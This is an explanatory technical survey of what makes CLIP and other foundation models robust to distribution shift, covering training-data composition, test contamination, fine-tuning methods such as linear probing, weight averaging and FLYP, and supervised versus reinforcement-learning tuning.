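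Researchers can also measure changes in a foundation model's features before choosing a task. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how far an image's feature vector moves under nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression, blur and changes in contrast. They scaled every vector to length 1 and found the smallest ball containing the vectors of all the image's edited versions. The ball's radius, which can be computed without labels, is 0 if the features never change and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions.

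Neither of the two main training methods was consistently better. For models of the same architecture and size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP models generally had larger radii than smaller ones, but the larger of two DINOv2 models had smaller radii.

These movements affected later tasks. Frosted-glass blur lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%. The accuracy of a linear probe on a larger DINOv2 model fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. For a given classifier, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so Liu and colleagues could predict accuracy on edited images quite well from the radius.

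Comparing different models by radius is less reliable, because stable features may not be useful. Features can also move a long way in directions that don't affect a linear probe's output. Stability also depends on general ability. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how consistently language models answered. A radius is therefore most informative alongside the model's accuracy on the unedited images.

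## Where the robustness of web-trained image models comes from

Before OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, years of research on training methods had barely improved the robustness of image models on new test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. The CLIP models were also much more robust on sketches, paintings and photographs of objects in odd positions. But CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways, including its captions, its training task and its 400 million training images, so it was unclear which of these had made it more robust.

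### How CLIP classifies without labels

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from dominating. They trained CLIP to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. They had first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, but it learned to recognise the ImageNet classes about 12 times more slowly than with matching.

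To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with the vector of one caption per class. Let s_k be the cosine similarity between the image and the caption for class k, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The probability of class k is then

p(k) = exp(c · s_k) / Σ exp(c · s_j),

where the sum runs over all classes and c is a scaling factor that CLIP learns in training, up to a maximum of 100. With c = 100, similarities of 0.30 for "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 for "a photo of a cat" give the dog a probability of over 99%. The caption vectors do the same job as the weights of a linear probe, except that CLIP computes them from words instead of fitting them to labelled images.

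The wording of the captions affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone could mean either. Putting each class name into "A photo of a ___." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million ImageNet labels that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP was weak at more specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images, finding tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects.

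*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models and found that CLIP was generally more robust only under natural shifts. An explanation of CLIP's robustness therefore has to account for why it handles new kinds of images better, not for a general resistance to disturbance.

### Ruling out captions, prompts and the loss

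Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images without a new experiment, citing Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who found that removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

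To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. One photograph in the class "drake" was titled "Reflected Duck". They trained one network on these texts in the same way as CLIP, and another with the same image architecture on the class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers then gave the caption-trained model OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised the model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

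These models were weak, however. The best one trained on captions alone scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so any difference in robustness would have been hard to detect. A larger experiment is more convincing. It used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on this collection do show effective robustness. The researchers started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered views. They fine-tuned it on 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full collection. Replacing the language model with simple text matching therefore reduced robustness only slightly.

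The team also tried over a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 58% on a new test set. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers the scores to about 35% and 29%. The drop between the two test sets shrinks from 12 points to 6, and on a logit line with a slope of 1 the degraded model would have an effective robustness of nearly 5 points. The gains from prompts were no larger than those from such random guessing.

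The loss did not appear to be the source of the robustness, because several methods that learn by matching altered views of the same image gave little or no effective robustness when the researchers applied them to ImageNet photographs. The remaining explanation was the training distribution. On this account, captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on a wide range of images that nobody had sorted into classes.

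Fang and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the greater diversity of web images, but they did not measure diversity, and their training experiments compared only two main sources of images. They also used ImageNet as the only reference for measuring robustness. Shi and colleagues later found that much of CLIP's extra robustness disappears when the reference also includes data like CLIP's training data.

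### Mixing data sources

If diversity were the main cause of robustness, training on several web sources together should make a model more robust than training on any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six collections of at least 5 million captioned images each. Four came from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and the other two (LAION and Conceptual Captions) came from the wider web.

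No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Models trained on Wikipedia's carefully curated data did not consistently beat those trained on minimally filtered sources.

The researchers then trained CLIP on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. This model's line lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between those two, and using all 30 million images did not raise it above the line for the better source. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave results on the same line as the equal mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how adding a new source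 would affect robustness without training a model on the combined data.

Extra data can still help when the line is intermediate, because a larger data set can move a model further up that line. But a mixture of two sources should be at least as diverse as either one, and models trained on the mixture were less robust than those trained on the better source alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that diversity itself produces robustness. The different strengths of the six sources suggest instead that robustness depends on how well the training images match the test. One possible reason for a good match is that the training data already contain the test images or very similar ones.

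### Near-copies of test images

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they may not be for a model trained on a large part of the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public dataset similar to the one OpenAI used to train CLIP, but of only 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 35% of those without any close counterpart.

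Such a correlation could arise because unusual sketches are harder to recognise, so the researchers removed the web images similar to the test sketches and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity with the vectors of an existing CLIP model. If the ImageNet training photograph most similar to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every web image that scored above 0.6 for that sketch. The remaining web images were no closer to any test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was. They started with 200 million LAION images, from which they had already removed duplicates, and added the ImageNet photographs.

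For ImageNet-Sketch this meant removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%, so the near-copies accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over that expected score. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

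This experiment ruled out sample contamination, the presence of copies or near-copies of test items in the training data, as the main cause. But it did not rule out domain contamination, in which the training data include images of the same kind as the test images without matching any of them. Removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog can leave thousands of sketches of cats, horses and other dogs in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and left open whether CLIP could recognise a sketched dog after training only on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things.

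### Training on photographs alone

Much of the same team studied that problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They calculated that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning, or more than 11 million, were still clear renditions. To find out how much these had contributed, they needed a training set with no renditions.

One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, using texture as the main criterion. Photographs and realistic computer images with fine texture counted as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand, for example, counted as ambiguous. Two other researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

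The team used these labels to train two classifiers, one to detect natural images and one to detect renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted from a validation set were classified correctly. At that threshold, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the set. Applied to the 200 million LAION images, the classifiers yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The researchers left out the rest. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, some of which contained both kinds of image. In a labelled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet-Painting, 101 were natural.

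They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives their average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
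| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, although it did slightly better on natural images than the model trained on a random sample. The random sample also contained many of the ambiguous images, so comparing the first and last rows does not isolate the effect of clear renditions. The second row shows their effect, because replacing some of the natural images with clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

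The two studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of contamination. CLIP does not need to have seen a particular sketch, or a near-duplicate of it, but it benefits greatly from having seen many other sketches. The later result does undercut the 2023 conclusion by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP had learned more generalisable features from the scale and diversity of its data. For sketches and paintings, much of CLIP's apparent out-of-distribution robustness came from having trained on the same kind of image.

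On the unusual photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP models, so seeing renditions does not explain this part of CLIP's robustness. Perhaps the web contains more photographs with odd angles and backgrounds than ImageNet does. That would be much harder to test, because there is no clear boundary around such photographs that a classifier could learn. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already pointed this out for ImageNet-A.

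OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as the largest of these models. The main evidence that the result holds at greater scale is that it changed little as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. For most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-only model stayed about 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. If a model could learn to recognise sketches from more photographs alone, that ratio should have risen. Expecting the same result at 400 million images or more is still an extrapolation, particularly as every run used the same fairly small image network.

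### What carries over from photographs to sketches

The natural-only model's 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on test sets with 200 or more classes. The classifier probably missed a few renditions, but some of what CLIP learns from photographs evidently carries over to renditions.

Better evidence for this comes from an experiment that added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The models had apparently learned features from the natural images that a modest number of renditions could then adapt to a new style. Still, adding a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a substantially larger number of natural images. The added renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images,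 though this benefit soon levelled off.

The study is inconsistent about which ratio of renditions to natural images gives the best overall accuracy for a fixed total number of images. The main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while the figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so only equal numbers fit both. The researchers also had only 16 million renditions, which limited how large the mixtures could be.

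These findings are compatible with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues observed, because the two studies mixed different things. Nguyen's sources each contained several kinds of images, so adding one source to another partly replaced useful images with less useful ones. In the present case, the mixture supplied a kind of image that had been completely missing, and replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Finding out which kinds of images a training set lacks therefore seems more useful than adding sources indiscriminately.

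### Unfamiliar inputs and biased task data

Many users fine-tune a pre-trained model on data for their own task instead of using it zero-shot, and this can reduce robustness. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pre-training helps a fine-tuned model after a distribution shift if the model would otherwise fail on something absent from the task data, such as night-time scenes after training on daytime photographs. They argue that it does not help if the model would fail because the task data taught it a misleading cue, such as the indoor background of most cat photographs, even if the data included some cats outdoors.

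A linear classifier shows why. Suppose each image has two features, the animal's shape x₁ and the darkness of the scene x₂, and the classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If every training photograph shows a fully lit scene, x₂ is always 0. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so w₂ never moves from its starting value. The general theorem, for logistic regression trained by gradient descent, is

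ŵ = w_ref + P w_init.

Here ŵ is the final weight vector, and w_ref depends only on the task data. P keeps only the part of the initial weights w_init in directions where the task data do not vary.

Suppose a dark photograph has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, its correct score is positive, and training has set w₁ to 2. If w₂ has a random initial value of −1, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, which is wrong. If pre-training has taught the model to ignore darkness, w₂ starts at 0 and the score is 2. But if darkness had varied in the task data and happened to correlate with one of the labels, training would have set w₂ according to that correlation, whatever value pre-training had given it.

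The theorem does not cover deep networks, so the researchers tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet, with four kinds of shift between the training and test images. Two shifts added something new to the test images, either an unfamiliar colour tint or upside-down pictures. The other two added nothing new, but either removed a correlation between tint and label that was present in the training images or changed how common the classes were. After fine-tuning, two pre-trained models (CLIP and AugReg) had substantial effective robustness to the new tint and the upside-down pictures, but almost none to the changes in correlation or class frequency.

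Real shifts usually involve both problems, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort shifted images by whether they could have come from ImageNet. They examined 55 pre-trained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. On sketches and other renditions, the models' effective robustness was much higher for images unlike those in ImageNet than for images resembling them. On ImageNetV2, which looks like ImageNet throughout, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images.

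"New" here means absent from the task data. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs may well have had similar sketches in its pre-training data. Pre-training therefore does help the user with sketches, but this does not show that the model can handle kinds of images absent from both stages of training.

Pre-training does not correct a biased data set, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined it with a method that does. They tested the combination on satellite images taken in later years than the task data, which had underrepresented some regions of the world. Pre-training raised effective robustness for the worst-performing region, and so did retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods corrected largely different errors, and using both raised effective robustness more than using either alone.

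Pre-training can also reduce the amount of unbiased data a user needs. In the CelebA face collection, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model that predicts hair colour tends to rely on gender and misclassify blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole collection gave it very little effective robustness to this problem. CLIP was accurate overall and much more robust when fine-tuned on just 64 images, made up of 32 pictures of women and an edited copy of each with only the hair colour changed to the opposite class, even though the set contained no men. Models trained from scratch on pictures edited in the same way also became more robust, but needed far more pictures to reach comparable accuracy.

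## What fine-tuning does to robustness

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but often less accurate on other kinds of images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured this with a large CLIP model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Used zero-shot, the model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five shifted test sets, which included sketches and photographs of objects in unusual settings. After full fine-tuning, it scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 68.6% on the shifted sets. A linear probe, which left CLIP's features unchanged, scored 85.2% and 72.6%.

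### How features become distorted

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning reduces robustness because it changes the output layer and the features at the same time.

A model with two inputs can show the problem. Let its output be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the new output layer. Suppose the correct answer is always 4x₁ + 4x₂ and pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. These features are perfect, because v = 4 gives the right answer for every input. But the task data only contain inputs with x₂ = 0, such as (1, 0), whose answer is 4.

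A linear probe raises v to 4 and stops. On the unfamiliar input (0, 1), it gives 4, which is correct.

Fine-tuning starts with an arbitrary output layer, say v = 1. On the training input, the error is e = 4 − vb₁. Gradient descent changes v in proportion to e·b₁ and b₁ in proportion to e·v. It never changes b₂, because its gradient is multiplied by x₂, which is 0. Since v and b₁ start out equal, they rise together until both are 2. The model then gets the training input right (2 × 2 = 4), but its output for (0, 1) is 2 × 1 = 2, because the output layer fits the enlarged b₁ and no longer fits the unchanged b₂. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping earlier would not help, because the output for (0, 1) equals v, which rises only from 1 to 2.

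In the linear classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, training did not change the weights in directions absent from the task data, which was an advantage. The extra layer here removes that advantage because training changes the output layer, which all directions share.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are perfect, a probe has no OOD error, while a fine-tuned model with a randomly initialised output layer has some throughout training. As the features get closer to perfect, the probe's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. The theorem guarantees errors in some of the directions missing from the task data, but not in all of them. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than the probe on the task's own distribution, because it can adjust the features to fit examples that an output layer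 alone could not.

### Training the probe first

The example also suggests a remedy. If fine-tuning starts from v = 4, the error is zero, so the parameters don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe and then fine-tuned the whole model from there. They compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts, mostly with CLIP and with models trained on images alone. In-distribution accuracy averaged 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for the probe alone, and 85.7% for the probe followed by fine-tuning. The table shows OOD accuracy for five of the shifts.

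| Task data and test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches; photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America; of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Some kinds of an animal; other kinds of it | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10; STL, a different image collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
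| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution (OOD). The probe had the lower OOD score on only two datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the data used for fine-tuning. It also did worse when the starting model had poorer features, scoring 66% OOD on the animal task compared with 71% for fine-tuning. Both exceptions fit the theory, which assumes good features and a large distribution shift.

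The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the two-input example one feature weight moves and the other does not. Starting from a trained probe reduced both movements roughly twentyfold. Also as predicted, early stopping did not bring fine-tuning up to the probe's accuracy. Even when the researchers used OOD test accuracy to choose when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

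Starting with a sensible output layer is not enough by itself to preserve robustness during fine-tuning. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started a smaller CLIP model's output layer from the caption vectors that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification. Full fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.7% to 54.8%, while training a probe first and then fine-tuning raised it to 60.5%. The caption vectors classify only 68.3% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 79.9% for a trained probe, so fine-tuning still has a lot to correct when it starts from them.

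### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues repaired the model after fine-tuning instead. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The combined model is the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra compute. With α = 0.5, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets. It was slightly better than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points better on the shifted sets, and it beat the original model on both.

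When fine-tuning has changed only the output layer, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 4 points higher than "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 1 point higher than "dog". The averaged model scores "dog" 1.5 points higher. Averaging works if the model that is more often right on a given kind of image is also the more confident one. Wortsman and colleagues largely found this, with the original model having larger margins under most distribution shifts and the fine-tuned model having larger margins on ImageNet.

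No such identity holds when every layer has changed. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually produces a model no better than chance. WiSE-FT seems to work because fine-tuning begins at the original weights and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the whole straight line between the original and fine-tuned models. Why the region has this shape is an open problem.

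Averaging also makes the result less dependent on the fine-tuning settings. Two runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten ended 0.3 points apart in ImageNet accuracy but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift. A developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy could not tell which run was more robust. After averaging, even the run with the higher learning rate was robust.

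### Tuning with the original loss

Goyal and colleagues changed the training task instead. Their method, FLYP, fine-tunes CLIP the same way it was pre-trained, by matching images with captions. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and keeps both of CLIP's networks, whereas the usual method discards the text network and trains an ordinary classifier. The table gives the results for the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet and on the same five shifts, before and after averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

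| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted sets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| Original loss (FLYP) | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Without averaging, FLYP is no more robust than training the probe first. It leads under distribution shift only after averaging, and ordinary fine-tuning gains the most from averaging. FLYP had a clearer advantage when labels were scarce. With 32 labelled examples per class, it reached 68.0% on classifying the sentiment of a sentence shown in an image, compared with 63.6% for the next best method.

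Nobody has a full explanation for the gain. Updating the text network doesn't seem to be enough, because doing so with the ordinary classification loss worked less well. Keeping the matching loss but freezing the text network was also worse. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference. The matching loss has an apparent flaw, since it treats two tumour images in the same batch as mismatches for each other's captions. But when Goyal and colleagues removed these false mismatches from a two-class tumour task, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They conclude that copying pre-training exactly matters, but this doesn't explain why it helps.

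### Restricting which features change

A method from May 2026 restricts fine-tuning to features that the original model already used. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) first train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for something recognisable, so a photograph of a fire truck might activate the directions for "ladder" and "red paint".

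During fine-tuning, the method adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. The first is ‖Δr − WΔs‖², where r is the image's feature vector, W is the dictionary, s is the strengths of the image's dictionary entries, and Δ is the change from the original model. It is zero if the dictionary can express the whole change. The second is the sum of the strengths of entries that were inactive in the original model. Strengthening "ladder" therefore doesn't increase this penalty if the original model had already detected a ladder, but activating a new entry does. The autoencoder is not used after training.

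The table gives the smaller CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet and on four distribution shifts after fine-tuning with each method. CAR-FT, CaRot and StarFT are other robust fine-tuning methods. CAR-FT uses the frozen text network to preserve CLIP's ability to recognize context, CaRot trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of itself, and StarFT uses captions with deliberately misleading details.

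| Method | ImageNet | Average of shifts | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 71.3 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 72.7 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 71.4 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 62.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 75.6 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 76.2 |
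| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 78.7 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 77.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 82.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 78.5 |

(CaRot's four shifted scores actually average 63.4, slightly less than the published 63.7.)

The new method scores 1.2 points higher than WiSE-FT (2021) on ImageNet but only 0.2 points higher under distribution shift. The dictionary itself adds very little. When Morelli and colleagues penalized the squared change in the features directly, ‖Δr‖², which needs no autoencoder, accuracy under shift averaged 64.5%. They acknowledge that the gain over such penalties is marginal and present the method mainly as a way to see and control what fine-tuning changes.

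In their measurements, only 19% of the dictionary entries active in the original model remained after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 43% for WiSE-FT, 67% for the plain penalty and 78% for the autoencoder method. Yet the other three methods were about equally accurate under shift, so preserving more entries beyond some point seems to matter little on these test sets.

Staying close to the original model can hurt performance when that model is bad at the task. On iWildCam, a benchmark for recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, zero-shot CLIP scored only 11.0 out of 100 on cameras absent from the task data. The score weights rare and common species equally. Full fine-tuning raised it to 35.6, the plain penalty to only 34.7, and the autoencoder method to 38.1, with an uncertainty of 1.6.

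The results for weight averaging on iWildCam conflict. Wortsman and colleagues reported a gain of 6.2 points under shift with α = 0.5. Goyal and colleagues chose α by in-distribution accuracy and found no gain for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues got 30.8 with α = 0.5 and 33.1 with the best α, both lower than the score for full fine-tuning. That comparison cannot be fair, because α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, so the best α should do at least as well. The discrepancy is probably because Morelli and colleagues took the fine-tuning score from another study. Wortsman and colleagues also used the large CLIP model, while the others used the smaller one. Averaging is therefore a good default when the original model already handles the task reasonably well, but it is less reliable otherwise.

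### Which pre-training data still matter after tuning

Fine-tuned models keep some of the robustness that comes from pre-training. Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on iWildCam were much more robust to new cameras than models trained on iWildCam alone. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pre-training data to find out which of its properties made the fine-tuned models more robust.

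The number of pre-training images affected robustness most. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pre-training. Using 25,000 helped noticeably, even though the iWildCam training set has 129,000. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones reduced robustness only slightly, and even a model pre-trained with five labels was more robust than one trained from scratch. For a fixed number of images, the number of classes they came from made no difference. Models pre-trained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were about as robust as those pre-trained only on its animals, even though every picture in the later task was meant to show an animal.

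These experiments made different comparisons from those on CLIP, in which the kind of training image mattered greatly and randomly removing images did not affect effective robustness, so the results do not necessarily conflict. CLIP failed on sketches when its training data contained none, whereas images of chairs and deer are both photographs, and wildlife cameras differ mostly in lighting and background. Content did matter when Ramanujan and colleagues moved further from photographs. Artificial fractal patterns helped much less than natural images, even when there were ten times as many of them. The tests of quantity also differed. Taori and colleagues removed images from the data set that defined the in-distribution test, while here the task data stayed the same and only the earlier training shrank.

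iWildCam is also an unusual choice. The researchers picked it because pre-training on ImageNet had helped more there than on other shifts, so data quantity may not dominate elsewhere to the same extent.

### Probing a different part of the model

A linear probe leaves the model's features unchanged, so the choice of features matters. It usually uses the last layer's output. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models to look for better features. They tried every layer and the intermediate steps within each one, such as the outputs of attention and normalisation.

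In one experiment on vision models, researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the usual place grew. This may be because the last layers specialise in distinctions that suit the pre-training data, though the experiment does not establish this.

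Across 15 vision models and 18 data sets, the best place to read features was most often in the last layer, so the middle is not the best default. But it was at a different step in that layer from the usual one. In 65% of cases, the best features came from the hidden units of the layer's feedforward network, which processes each image patch separately. Reading these units in the last layer improved accuracy in 64% of cases. On natural shifts and unfamiliar image styles, it did so in 89% of 28 cases, by 1.8 points on average. In language models, a fixed place about 60% of the way through captured 86% of the gain available from the best place, compared with 42% for the fixed choice in vision models.

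The researchers chose the best layers by test accuracy, so their gains are upper limits. A user facing a new shift would have to choose a layer without seeing labels from the shifted data. The fixed choices avoid this problem for individual tasks, although the researchers picked them after seeing the same overall results.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on answers written by a person or another model, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. The two methods can make a model equally accurate while changing it by different amounts.

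Suppose a model answers "7 × 8" with "56" 30% of the time, with "The answer is 56" 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. A very simple form of reinforcement learning collects the model's correct answers and trains on them. Three-quarters of these are the short form, so the new model gives "56" 75% of the time and the longer form 25% of the time. A supervised data set might contain only the longer form, and the model would then learn to give that every time. Both models are always right. The usual measure of distance between the new probabilities q and the old ones p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

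Σ q · ln(q/p).

The tuned model's distance from the original is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, with reinforcement learning and ln 10, or about 2.30, with supervised tuning. No model that always answers correctly could be closer to the original than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

*RL's Razor* (2025) ties the forgetting of earlier abilities to how far fine-tuning moves a model from the original. This would give reinforcement learning an advantage, because it tends to stay closer. Chu and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion about new situations in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, limiting the change in CLIP's features preserved its robustness. But supervised tuning on answers close to the model's own would also keep it near the original. And if the model never produces a good answer, reinforcement learning has nothing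 to reinforce, so supervised examples have to come first. The damage also depends on the starting model, as the results on very long pre-training showed.

The two methods can also work together. Long supervised tuning tends to make a model's first answer more accurate but its answers less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses WiSE-FT to combine the variety of early checkpoints with the accuracy of later ones. Reinforcement learning reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from an early or late checkpoint.

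### Base and instruction-tuned models

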